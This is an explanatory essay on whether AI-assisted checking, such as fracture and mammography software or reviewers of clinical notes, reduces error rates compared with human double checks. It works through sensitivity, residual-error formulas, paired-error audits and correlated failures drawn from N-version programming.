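# Whether AI-assisted verification reduces error rates compared with human checking alone, and how to measure it

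## What a second check does, and the argument for adding a machine

AI-assisted verification uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system to check work that people do or check themselves. A hospital may run image-reading software on X-rays that a doctor has already read, and a benefits office may run a language model on applications that a caseworker has already decided. Organisations adopt these systems to reduce mistakes in the finished work or to get the same quality with fewer people, and often hope to do both. Whether mistakes decrease depends as much on the people as on the software.

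When someone goes to an urgent care centre with an injured wrist after a fall, a radiographer takes an X-ray, and a nurse or doctor, often not a specialist in reading X-rays, decides whether the bone is broken. A radiologist's definitive report may come days or weeks later. According to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence's guidance for the health service in England, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), clinicians miss a fracture or diagnose it late in around 3% to 10% of cases. According to a 2026 trial protocol, *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, English emergency departments order 2.1 million X-rays a year, and clinicians miss a fracture in an estimated 3.7% to 8.7% of them. That would be about 78,000 to 183,000 missed fractures a year.

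NICE has let hospitals use four AI products that mark possible fractures on the image, on condition that the makers gather more evidence. It rates the clinical risk as low, because the software is used in addition to standard care and health professionals still make the treatment decisions.

Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, tested such a product at a university hospital in Leipzig. They scheduled the software for every second day while junior surgeons read children's X-rays out of hours, and senior radiologists re-read the X-rays the next day. The senior radiologists revised 35 of 405 diagnoses (8.6%) made without the software and 15 of 262 (5.7%) made with it. The revision rate fell by about a third, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from a 63% fall to a 19% rise. The software alone found 93% of the fractures,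 yet on the best estimate it removed only about a third of the doctors' errors, a difference that needs explaining.

### The terms, on one table of counts

An *item* is one unit of work that someone checks, such as an X-ray, a form, a claim in a paper, or a function in a program. An item contains an *error* when its recorded result is wrong, as when a doctor records a broken wrist as unbroken. A *second check* is a further examination of work that a person has already done or checked. Hospitals used second checks long before AI. For example, two nurses verify the patient and the drug before giving a high-risk medicine. The review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes a range of practice, from independent verification to "primed" confirmation, in which the nurses do not reach their answers separately. Whether the checks are independent also matters a good deal when a machine does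 one of them.

Suppose people have finished 10,000 items and got 300 of them wrong. A machine then checks all 10,000 and *flags* 635 as possibly containing an error.

| | Wrong items | Correct items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 485 | 635 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 9,215 | 9,365 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The 150 wrong items without a flag are the machine's *missed errors*. The 485 flags on correct items are *false alarms*. *Sensitivity* is the share of real errors that a checker flags, in this case 150 of 300, or 50%. *Specificity* is the share of correct items that a checker leaves alone: 9,215 of 9,700, or 95%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flags that point to a real error, and it comes to only 150 of 635, or 24%. A machine that is right about 95% of correct items can still be wrong about three flags in four, simply because correct items are so much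 more common than wrong ones. (Computer scientists call sensitivity "recall", a word that doctors in screening programmes use for asking a person back for more tests. "Sensitivity" and "call-back" avoid the confusion.)

Positive predictive value varies widely. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers examined 316 flags that an AI checker had raised on 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263 as genuine mistakes, a positive predictive value of 83%. The checker also flagged 60% of 90 errors that the researchers had inserted on purpose. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (2024), Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues ran software on 25,104 chest X-rays whose reports radiologists had already signed. The software flagged 5,289, and two rounds of human review confirmed 35 of those flags as relevant missed findings, a positive predictive value of about 0.7%. The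 two figures measure somewhat different things, because Topff and colleagues counted only findings that could change a patient's care, while *To Err Is Human* counted any real mistake, including small ones. The chest software's sensitivity can't be calculated from the study because nobody re-read the X-rays it didn't flag.

Two more terms describe what happens after a flag. An *introduced error* occurs when someone changes correct work because of a flag or suggestion, for instance by putting a cast on an unbroken wrist. The *residual error rate* is the share of items that are still wrong after all checking and correction. This is the rate that affects patients and benefit claimants. The table does not include it, because a flag changes nothing until someone acts on it.

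### Four arrangements under one name

People use "AI-assisted verification" for at least four ways of dividing the work, and studies of one do not settle the question for another.

The AI may check after the human has finished. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes this at four breast-screening sites in Hungary. Two radiologists read every mammogram (a breast X-ray) without AI, as before. Another radiologist then reviewed the mammograms that the first two had passed as normal but the software had flagged. In live use on 15,953 screens, this extra check produced 1,186 flags, which led to 48 more call-backs and 11 more cancers detected. The chest X-ray software also ran after the report had been signed.

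The AI may also show its view during the human's work, as the fracture software did in Leipzig. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) calls the screening version a concurrent overlay. The software's marks appear on the image while the radiologist reads it, and the radiologist alone decides. This keeps the human step but changes it, because the person may see the AI's answer before forming their own.

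In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, so AI could replace one of them. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a system intended for this purpose on British mammograms. When the software and the remaining radiologist disagree, another human usually settles the case.

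Finally, the AI may select which items a second person checks. In one version, which *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening* calls "double reader triage", the first radiologist reads every mammogram. If the radiologist and the software both classify a mammogram as normal, no second person reads it; otherwise it goes to a second reader as usual. In other versions, the software clears the lowest-risk images without any human reading them. Sossavi and colleagues found that triage schemes cut the number of initial readings by 44% to 70%, which is the main reason for using them.

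A check adds a layer to otherwise unchanged human work only if it comes after the human. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice matters within a single set of mammograms. Two radiologists read the images of 15,356 women in Germany without seeing the software's output, and the software scored the same images separately. Any suspicious case went to a consensus meeting. This let the researchers work out what different combinations of radiologists and software would have found.

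| Who reads | Cancers found, of 115 | Cases sent to consensus | Call-backs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 | 689 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 115 | 2,264 | 838 |
| One radiologist and AI | 111 | 1,848 | 704 |

The perfect score in the middle row is partly an artefact, because the 115 cancers are those that at least one of the three readers found, and the table leaves out any tumour that all three missed. The bottom row, where software replaces one radiologist, is more instructive. An average radiologist alone found only 88 of the 115, so the replacement removes part of the human check and relies on the software to make up the loss. It seems to have done so here, since one radiologist with software found six more cancers than two radiologists did, though a difference of that size could be chance. But replacing a reader mostly tests whether a programme can manage with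 less human labour, which is a fair question but a different one from whether adding a check reduces errors.

### Why a second check should help, and five premises

The argument for adding a machine seems simple. Finished work contains some errors, and another check will find a few of them without making the work worse, so fewer must remain. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, observe that health systems often bring language models into clinical work on the assumption that a second automated check "can only reduce error". NICE's case for low clinical risk is a more careful version of the same argument.

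The conclusion does follow, but only with five premises in place.

1. The machine catches some errors that the person left. In *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, which compares fracture software with radiologists, the software detected fractures in 63 cases that the radiologist had missed, and the radiologist identified 71 fractures that the software had not flagged. Each had something to offer the other. Where person and machine stumble over the same items, neither does.

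2. The person acts on true flags. When radiologists in that study could consult the software at their own discretion, they were right more often than the software when they reported a fracture, but they found a smaller share of the fractures than it did alone. They may have overlooked subtle fractures that it had correctly marked.

3. The person works as carefully as before. NICE itself warns that staff may come to over-rely on fracture software and lose skill, and that they may look less closely for conditions other than fractures. Its suggested remedy is that they interpret the X-ray before they see the software's result.

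4. False alarms do little damage. Dismissing one costs time, whereas believing one can cost a correct result. The first reviewer of the chest X-ray flags spent about three seconds on each and threw out 99% of them. That keeps introduced errors rare, though three seconds is not long for a true flag to make its case either, and the study gives no count of relevant findings that the reviewer dismissed.

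5. The errors that disappear are the ones that matter. Only nine of the next-day revisions in Leipzig led to a relevant change in the child's treatment, eight of them without the software and one with it. A tool could halve the number of revisions and leave those nine untouched.

Safety researchers have already studied this problem outside software. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan argued that adding security forces to protect nuclear sites can increase the risks they are meant to reduce. Donald Norman, a writer on design and human error, summarised the reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). Backups often share a weakness, as in a DC-10 airliner whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through the same part of the fuselage. People who know that others will also check tend to check less thoroughly, and people who feel safer take more risks.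 Norman added that dedicated workers will get round any safeguard that stops them doing their job.

The argument for adding a machine assumes that it catches what the person missed and that the person checks as carefully as before. A shared weakness undermines the first assumption, and slacker checking and greater risk-taking undermine the second. A reviewer who dismisses flags to get through the queue is an example of Norman's dedicated worker. Norman also cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. He suspected that having so many reviewers was part of the cause. That is a guess about one accident, and none of these mechanisms shows that adding a machine fails to reduce errors. Showing that would require knowing how large each effect is.

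### The bookkeeping

One formula holds all the premises except the last:

residual error rate = (e + d)(1 − s·c) + (1 − e − d)·f·w

- e is the error rate that the human leaves when working without the machine.
- d is the extra error rate that comes from relaxed care once the machine is there.
- s is the machine's sensitivity to the errors that remain after the human's work.
- c is the share of true flags that the person acts on.
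- f is the share of correct items on which the machine raises a false alarm.
- w is the share of false alarms that lead someone to spoil correct work.

The first half counts errors that survive. The human now leaves e + d of them, the machine flags a share s of these, and the human corrects a share c of the flagged errors, so the check removes a share s·c and the rest remain. The second half counts introduced errors. A share f of the correct items attracts a false alarm, and a share w of those alarms introduces an error.

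This example uses the same 10,000 items, with e = 3%, s = 50%, c = 80%, f = 5% and w = 4%. If people work as carefully as before, they leave 300 errors. The machine flags 150 of these, and people correct 120. The machine also wrongly flags 485 of the 9,700 correct items, and about 19 of those become errors. That leaves about 199 errors, a third fewer than the 300 left by people working alone. The next two rows change only d.

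| Extra errors from relaxed care | Errors before the machine's check | Corrected | Introduced | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 120 | 19 | 199 |
| 1 percentage point | 400 | 160 | 19 | 259 |
| 2 percentage points | 500 | 200 | 19 | 319 |

Two points of relaxation make the finished work worse than it would be without the machine. An office that logged only successful catches would not notice, because its log would show 200 corrections instead of 120 and the tool would appear to be working better.

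Without false alarms, the gain disappears when (e + d)(1 − s·c) = e, that is, when d = e·s·c/(1 − s·c). With s·c at 40%, this is two thirds of e, or two percentage points. False alarms lower it to about 1.7, so a person who used to get 3 items in 100 wrong would have to get 4.7 wrong to cancel the gain. Whether people become that much less accurate depends on how they respond when the machine flags an item and when it doesn't. The formula also assumes that the machine catches the extra errors as readily as the old ones. If people become less careful only with the kind of item that the machine handles well, the damage will be smaller.

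The values for false alarms are plausible. In the Hungarian programme, about 1,175 of the 1,186 flags did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. These false alarms affected roughly 8% of the mammograms that two radiologists had passed. Of the 1,175, 37 led to a call-back for a woman without cancer, so w is about 3% if an unneeded call-back counts as an introduced error. By that count the added check did more harm than good, removing 11 errors and introducing 37, though a missed cancer and an unnecessary appointment are not equally serious.

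*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) applies a similar calculation to SNAP, the programme that helps poorer American households buy food. From 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefit costs if their payment error rate is 6% or more. In the paper's simulation, an AI system flags 80% of the errors it could detect and a reviewer corrects 80% of the flagged errors they review, so reviewing every flag removes 64% of detectable errors. Many errors are not detectable because they leave no trace in the file, as when an applicant never mentioned a second job. Reviewing only the AI's flags brought 19 of the 27 jurisdictions at or above the 6% threshold below it, but this number ranged from 14 to 27 depending on the assumption about which errors leave a trace.

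The simulation includes no equivalent of d or w. It assumes that caseworkers keep making errors at the historical rate, and that a false flag takes five minutes of a reviewer's time and harms no one. It therefore estimates what the flags could achieve if people stayed as careful as they were and never made a correct case wrong. Chohlas-Wood leaves open whether real systems detect errors as well as the simulated one does.

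The easiest term to misread is s, the share of the cases a person got wrong that the software finds. Manufacturers normally report the share of all fractures or all cancers that it finds, and a competent person finds most of those too. The cases that people get wrong tend to be the hard ones. This makes the Leipzig figures look less odd. The formula gives a third fewer revisions when s·c is about one third and nothing else changes, which is compatible with a sensitivity of 93% to fractures in general. The trial was too small to estimate s·c precisely, and its data cannot separate errors that the software didn't flag from flags that the doctors ignored.

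Kelly and colleagues measured the difference on 115,973 British mammograms with more than three years of follow-up. The software flagged 91.3% of the cancers that human readers had detected at screening. It flagged 25.0% of interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, and 25.1% of cancers found only at the next round. Some of these later-diagnosed tumours may have been invisible on the earlier image, so they were not necessarily all readers' mistakes. But these are the cases a second check is meant to catch, so a buyer who used 91% for s would overestimate it by a factor of more than three.

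If s falls from 50% to 25% in the worked example, the machine leaves about 259 errors instead of 199, even if people stay just as careful. The margin for relaxation shrinks even faster, and 50 extra slips in 10,000 items (half a percentage point) are then enough to cancel the benefit.

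## How well people check without a machine

In the worked example, people checking without AI were assumed to leave errors in 3% of items. In a real study, researchers have to measure that rate, and first they have to choose who does the human checking. They could use one person, two people who work separately, or one person with more time or a better checklist. This choice can determine whether AI appears to reduce errors. If a second radiologist finds ten more of every hundred cancers, and software also helps a lone radiologist find ten more, the software is an improvement over one radiologist but not over two.

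### One radiologist or two

The best figures come from breast screening, because some programmes record each radiologist's verdict separately and national registries later show which women had cancer. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) analysed 257,671 mammograms from one Danish region. Two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing each other's verdict. When they disagreed, a highly experienced radiologist saw both verdicts and decided, a step known as arbitration. Doctors found 2,041 cancers, either through screening or within the next two years. The first radiologist alone flagged 1,301 of them, a sensitivity of 63.7%, and the full procedure flagged 1,509, or 73.9%.

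The full procedure found those 208 extra cancers without adding false alarms. Specificity was 97.8% for the first radiologist and 97.9% for the full procedure, because arbitration can reject a call-back that only one radiologist wanted. Arbitration also rejects some correct call-backs. The first radiologist wanted to call back 39 women who later turned out to have an interval cancer, and the final decision was to call back at most 30 of them. The main drawback was the extra work of reading every mammogram a second time and holding 7,434 arbitrations, about 1,270 extra readings for each extra cancer.

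Other programmes also gain from a second radiologist, though by different amounts. In *Screening mammography*, von Euler-Chelpin, Lillholm and colleagues (2018) followed 54,808 women in and around Copenhagen. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* compares eight radiologists working alone and in pairs, and *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* covers 28,636 women. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) quote higher figures than the Danish ones, but these come from an earlier study of 418,041 women and 110 radiologists rather than from their own Australian data.

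| Source | Sensitivity, one radiologist | Sensitivity, two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Elhakim and colleagues | 63.7% | 73.9% |
| von Euler-Chelpin and colleagues | 65.6% (first), 61.6% (second) | 72.0% |
| *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* | 63.9% | 68.6% |
| Earlier study quoted by Jiang and colleagues | 73% | 85% |
| *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* | 87.8% | 94.8% |

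A second radiologist adds about 5 to 12 percentage points to sensitivity. The sensitivities themselves vary much more than these gains, partly because of how missed cancers are counted. The 94.8% in the last row implies a total of 156 cancers, but the programme recorded 148 cancers found at screening and 16 interval cancers, which makes 164. Counting all 16 interval cancers as missed would lower the figure to 90%. A sensitivity from one programme is therefore a poor baseline for software tested in another. A fair comparison has to test radiologists and software on the same women, with the same rule for what counts as a miss.

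The benefit of a second reading also depends on who does it. In the study of eight radiologists, second readers found 37 cancers that the first reader had missed, and the two breast specialists in the group found 25 of them. Seniority is a less reliable guide than specialization. In the Copenhagen area, the first reader is normally the junior one. First readers there found more cancers than second readers (379 against 356) but also raised more false alarms (1,560 against 1,291).

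Two radiologists would do better still if their misses were unrelated. Of the 578 cancers in the Copenhagen data, the first reader missed 34% and the second 38%. If those misses were unrelated, both readers would have missed the same cancer in 13% of cases (34% × 38%), or about 76. According to the published counts, the final verdict missed 162 cancers and each reader had flagged only nine of these, so both must have missed at least 144, nearly twice as many as expected by chance. Some of these tumours may have been invisible at the time.

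Jiang and colleagues asked a panel of experienced radiologists to re-examine the earlier mammograms of 729 women with cancer. Two radiologists had passed each mammogram as normal, but the panel judged that they had missed a visible cancer in 24.8% of cases. The true share of avoidable misses may be lower, because the panel knew that every woman had cancer and could compare the old image with the new one, which makes a faint tumour much easier to see.

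Adding still more people brings diminishing returns. *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images* (2020) reports a reader study in which 14 radiologists assessed 720 examinations. Individual radiologists found 62.1% of the cancers on average, while a majority vote of all 14 found 76.8%. The vote also raised specificity from 85.2% to 94.6%. The gain of about 15 points in cancers found is not much larger than that of the best pairs in the table. The comparison is loose because voting works differently from arbitration and these radiologists were taking part in an experiment.

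### Double checks of medicines

The evidence for double-checking medicines is much more limited. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) searched six databases and found one randomised trial on real wards. It ran for 46 weeks on three wards for older patients in Australia. Two wards switched halfway through between having one nurse and two nurses give each medicine, and the third used two throughout. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. Using one nurse saved 17.1 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses, so preventing each error took about 20 extra hours, and it was unclear whether patients benefited.

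The same review describes a children's hospital in Glasgow whose pharmacy began to require two people to check every drug before dispensing it. Staff reported 18 dispensing errors in the 22 months before the change and 21 in the 43 months after it, a fall from 9.8 a year to about 6. But Alsulami and colleagues suspect that many errors went unreported. Across the whole hospital, 130 of 195 reported medication errors had occurred despite a double check. This figure means little without the number of doses that staff double-checked. If they double-checked nearly everything, most errors would have passed a double check however well it worked.

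A later review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), covers 13 studies and rates three as good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double checking, one found no difference, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking policy. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

Part of the problem is that hospital staff often don't do the check that policy requires. At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers shadowed 298 nurses as they gave medicines. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did this for 36 doses. For another 3,296 they did a "primed" check, in which one nurse gives the other some of the details to be checked, such as the name of the drug. The observers counted 72 errors per 100 doses where nurses had double-checked and 71 where they had skipped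 or not finished the check. These rates are so high because they include any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. Nurses made fewer errors when they chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it. They may have chosen doses they were unsure about, where a second opinion helps more, but an observational study can't rule out other differences between those doses and the rest.

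In simulations, the checks are often incomplete as well. Participants in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an exercise with deliberate mistakes in the preparation of an opioid, carried out a median of one of the seven steps in the double check. Only 55% noticed that the drug had the wrong strength or form. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that staff made before the double check and could still have corrected. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses had checked the step that contained the error but didn't notice it.

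Simulation trials can show what a proper independent check achieves, which the evidence above does not. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that two nurses caught more errors than one in a simulation, though many errors still got through. The most informative test, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (March 2026), was a randomised simulation trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses worked in pairs to prepare medicines with planted errors. They caught 66.3% of the errors when one nurse checked alone and 77.7% when both nurses checked each dose separately.

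| Nurses | Single check | Independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

All of the benefit of double checking came from experienced nurses. Early-career nurses appeared to do worse with it, which could easily be chance, but there is no sign that they did better. Hospitals often defend double checking as protection against inexperience, but this evidence doesn't support that. Double checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

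### Why the second person adds less than expected

If one nurse catches 66.3% of errors and a second nurse catches 66.3% of the remainder, the pair should catch 88.6%. Pairs in the trial achieved about half of that improvement over a single check. One reason is that some errors are hard for everyone to catch, as with the tumours that both radiologists missed. Three other reasons relate to how people check.

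One is reliance on the partner, the slacker checking that Norman warned about and psychologists call social loafing. To measure it, the researchers compared how many errors a nurse caught when checking alone with how many the same nurse caught as the first of two checkers. The task was the same in both conditions, except that the first of two checkers knew a colleague would check afterwards. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when nobody was going to check after them. This is the relaxed care that d stands for in the formula, but with a human partner instead of a machine. Laziness may not explain all of the difference, because working beside a more senior colleague could also distract or intimidate a new nurse. In the interviews and surveys that Alsulami and colleagues reviewed, some nurses had already worried that double checking reduced their sense of responsibility and encouraged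 deference to authority.

Even a hint can prime a second checker who never sees the first checker's answer. A nurse who hears "ten milligrams of morphine" before looking at the syringe is confirming a number, whereas a nurse who works out the dose from the chart might arrive at a different one. The primed nurse's agreement is much weaker evidence that the dose is right, because it can repeat the first nurse's mistake. The Sydney figures fit this account, since almost all checks there were primed and errors were no rarer with them. They don't prove it, because the observers saw only 36 independent checks, too few to compare the two kinds. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* concludes that a record of two nurses completing a check does not establish that they checked independently. A study that takes its human baseline from such records may be comparing the machine with checks that were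 signed for but not done independently.

The third mechanism is rarity. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are uncommon, apparently because they get used to finding nothing and stop looking sooner. In a 2005 study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when one image in a hundred did. Targets are nearly as rare in breast screening, with about eight cancers per 1,000 mammograms in the Danish data.

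The rarity of errors on real wards also limits how far the nursing trial's results apply. The trial included 640 chances to catch an error across 1,160 doses, whereas the Australian wards recorded two or three errors per 1,000 doses. Nurses who keep finding mistakes have reason to stay alert, so on an ordinary shift both single nurses and pairs would probably catch a smaller share of errors than they did in the simulation. We cannot tell from the trial whether the gap between them would shrink or grow.

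The trial also left out another human baseline, one nurse with the five extra minutes, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the second person and how much from the additional time. A nurse with better instructions is another possible baseline. In a Canadian simulation that Alsulami and colleagues describe, ten nurses checked chemotherapy pumps with an old checklist and with a new one that explicitly told them to check the patient's identity. They caught 3 of 20 identity errors with the old list and 16 of 20 with the new one. Overall detection rose only from 51% to 59%, and the nurses were no better at spotting wrongly programmed pumps. A small change to the human check can evidently help nurses catch most errors of one kind, so a machine that excels at catching the same kind would show a much larger advantage over the old checklist than over the new one.

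### When the draft comes from a machine

In some offices and clinics, software now writes the first draft, and human checking alone means that a person reads it unaided. Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted patient messages and asked physicians to review them. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). They noticed missing information about as often as wrong statements. A single nurse caught far more in the medication trial, about two thirds, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The physicians' results do not support the idea that a clinician's signature makes an AI draft safe.

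*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written notes with clinicians' notes, using 385 consultations in five countries. The researchers work for the firm that sells the AI software, so they have an interest in the result. Clinicians without AI help found errors in 6.2% of the AI notes, and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%. If the automated reviewer was right every time, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the faulty notes, which would be close to the result for the physicians in Biro's experiment.

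The gap could equally come from different standards for what counts as an error. The firm deliberately set the two methods to different sensitivities and presents the figures as bounds on the true rate. A clinician may reasonably dismiss a small omission that a stricter reviewer would count as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave one AI model the same 1,295 suspected errors twice, it confirmed 9.3% under a demanding standard of proof and 79.0% under a lenient one. They run automated checks of this kind commercially, so they have an interest of their own. The note-writing firm was grading its own product, which looks better under the lower figure. It has not published its automated reviewer, so outsiders can't tell how many of the extra notes contained errors that the clinicians should have caught.

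## Errors that people and machines share

A second check removes only the errors that the second checker doesn't repeat. Two people often make the same errors, as the radiologists in the Copenhagen data did. A machine may be a better second checker than another person if its errors fall on different items from the first checker's. Testing this requires comparing the person's and the machine's errors item by item.

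Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals run a *paired-error audit* before they adopt a language model. Clinicians record a diagnosis and a plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both against a reference standard, the procedure used to decide which answers are wrong. Each case falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the clinician and the model were each right or wrong. They illustrate this with an invented example of 1,000 cases.

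| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinician alone is wrong in 80 cases, and the model could help correct these errors. The model alone is wrong in 60 cases, where a clinician who deferred to it would make a new mistake. Both are wrong in the remaining 15, which are the *shared errors*. When a question has only two possible answers, a shared error produces no disagreement, so nothing alerts anyone to it. A diagnosis has many possible answers, so two wrong ones may differ enough to prompt another look.

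The bottom half of the table also gives a value for s, the machine's sensitivity to the errors that people leave. The clinicians made 95 errors and the model was right in 80 of those cases, so s could be as high as 84%. That number can't be calculated from the clinicians' accuracy and the model's accuracy alone.

### Accuracy, agreement and correlation

Suppose a person gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no items wrong, and a manager can choose between three tools that are each 90% accurate.

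| Tool | Errors shared with the person | Human errors it catches | Items on which tool and person agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 10 | 90 | 82% |
| C | 0 | 100 | 80% |

Tools A and C have the same accuracy score, although tool A would catch none of the staff's errors and tool C would catch all of them. Choosing the tool that agrees most often with the staff would mean choosing tool A. Choosing by disagreement is also unreliable, because a tool that guessed at random would disagree with the staff half the time. Nor does high agreement prove that a person and a tool share errors. If each is right 99% of the time, they must agree on at least 98% of yes-or-no items, even if they never make the same error.

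The manager needs to know the *error correlation*, which measures how much more often two checkers err on the same items than their error rates would predict by chance. Tool A's errors correlate perfectly with the person's. Tool B's errors are unrelated to the person's, since a tool that is wrong on 10% of all items would by chance be wrong on 10 of the person's 100 errors. Tool C's errors are negatively correlated with the person's.

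A short derivation puts this into a formula. Let H equal 1 when the human is wrong on an item and 0 otherwise, and let M do the same for the machine. The product H × M equals 1 only when both are wrong, so its average over all items is the shared error rate. Statisticians define the covariance of H and M as the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Rearranging that definition gives

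P(both wrong) = P(human wrong) × P(machine wrong) + covariance

The product on the right is the overlap expected by chance, and the covariance is the actual overlap minus that product. In the audit example, the overlap expected by chance is 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71%, or about seven cases in 1,000. The actual overlap is 1.5%, so the covariance is 0.79 percentage points.

Researchers convert the covariance into a correlation coefficient, phi, so that they can compare pairs of checkers with different error rates. Phi is 0 when two checkers share as many errors as expected by chance, and 1 when they make exactly the same errors.

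phi = covariance / √[P(human wrong) × P(human right) × P(machine wrong) × P(machine right)]

In the audit example, phi is 0.0079 / 0.0772, or about 0.10. The two checkers share 2.1 times as many errors as chance predicts, even though most people would call a correlation of 0.10 weak. The effect is large because errors are rare. Chance alone would produce an overlap of only 0.71%, and a phi of 0.10 adds a tenth of the 7.7% denominator, which more than doubles that overlap. The same phi would raise shared errors by only a tenth, from 25% to 27.5%, if both checkers were wrong half the time, but would multiply them by about 11 if both were wrong 1% of the time.

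Doubling the shared errors lowers s only modestly. If the errors were unrelated, the model would have been right in about 92.5% of the cases that clinicians got wrong; with the observed overlap, it was right in about 84%. This loss is tolerable if the extra shared errors are minor, so Amoei and colleagues suggest a separate, stricter limit for cases in which an error could seriously harm the patient.

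### How little 1,000 cases can show

One suggestion for ordinary cases is that a hospital might reject a model if the shared error rate is more than 1.2 times what chance predicts. In the example, chance predicts 7.1 shared errors per 1,000 cases, so the limit is about 8.6. An audit of 1,000 cases can't tell those two rates apart. Under this rule, an audit is inconclusive whenever the 95% confidence interval includes the limit, so a model passes with 1,000 cases only if the audit finds two shared errors or fewer. Even a model whose errors are unrelated to the clinicians' would pass only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits.

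The audit is somewhat better at detecting too many shared errors. The 15 observed give a rate of 1.5%, with a confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.5%. The whole interval is just above the limit, so the hospital in the example would reject the model. With 14 shared errors, the result would have been inconclusive, so a pair with a true rate of 1.5% would clearly fail only about half the time.

Few hospitals could establish the right answer for 20,000 cases, and those that did would have to repeat the work after every major update to the model. A new version can be more accurate overall but a worse check if a larger share of its remaining errors are ones that clinicians also make. As of October 2026, Amoei and colleagues knew of no published four-cell table that compared unaided clinicians with a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases. The best theory and the cleanest experiment on shared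 errors come from software engineering in the 1980s.

### Why separate checkers fail together

N-version programming adapts an idea from hardware to make software very reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Reliability estimates for this method assumed that the versions would fail independently. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that this assumption almost never holds, even when the teams never communicate.

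Their argument starts with the difficulty of each input. Call it θ, the share of all programmers whose program would fail on that input. For two programs picked at random, the chance that both fail on the input is θ × θ, because the programmers worked separately. The overall rate of joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs, and a basic identity in statistics says that

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

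If the two programs failed independently, their joint failure rate would be the square of the average failure rate. The actual joint rate differs from this by the variance in difficulty across inputs, so that variance is the covariance between the programs' failures. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose that nine in ten X-rays are easy and any reader gets 1% of them wrong, while one in ten is hard and any reader gets 40% of those wrong. Each reader is then wrong on 490 of 10,000 X-rays. If the errors were unrelated, two readers would both be wrong on about 24 X-rays. Instead, they are both wrong on about 161, nearly seven times as many, although neither has influenced the other. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) explain in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that when one checker has failed on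 an item, the item is probably difficult, so another checker is more likely to fail on it too.

Shared errors can greatly reduce the benefit of redundancy. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 runs. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would cut failures more than 100,000-fold, but in their model the cut was roughly 100-fold. Getting below one failure in a billion runs would take 17 programs in the model, compared with five under independence. They invented the distribution of difficulty for this example because nobody had measured one, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

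Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped the earlier assumption that the same inputs are hard for every version of a program. They let the versions come from different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The rate of shared errors then differs from chance by the covariance between the two patterns, which can be negative. Suppose a person gets 1% of one kind of X-ray wrong and 9% of another, and a machine has the opposite pattern. If the two kinds are equally common, each checker is wrong on 5% of the X-rays. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on 25 of 10,000 X-rays, but here they are both wrong on only nine.

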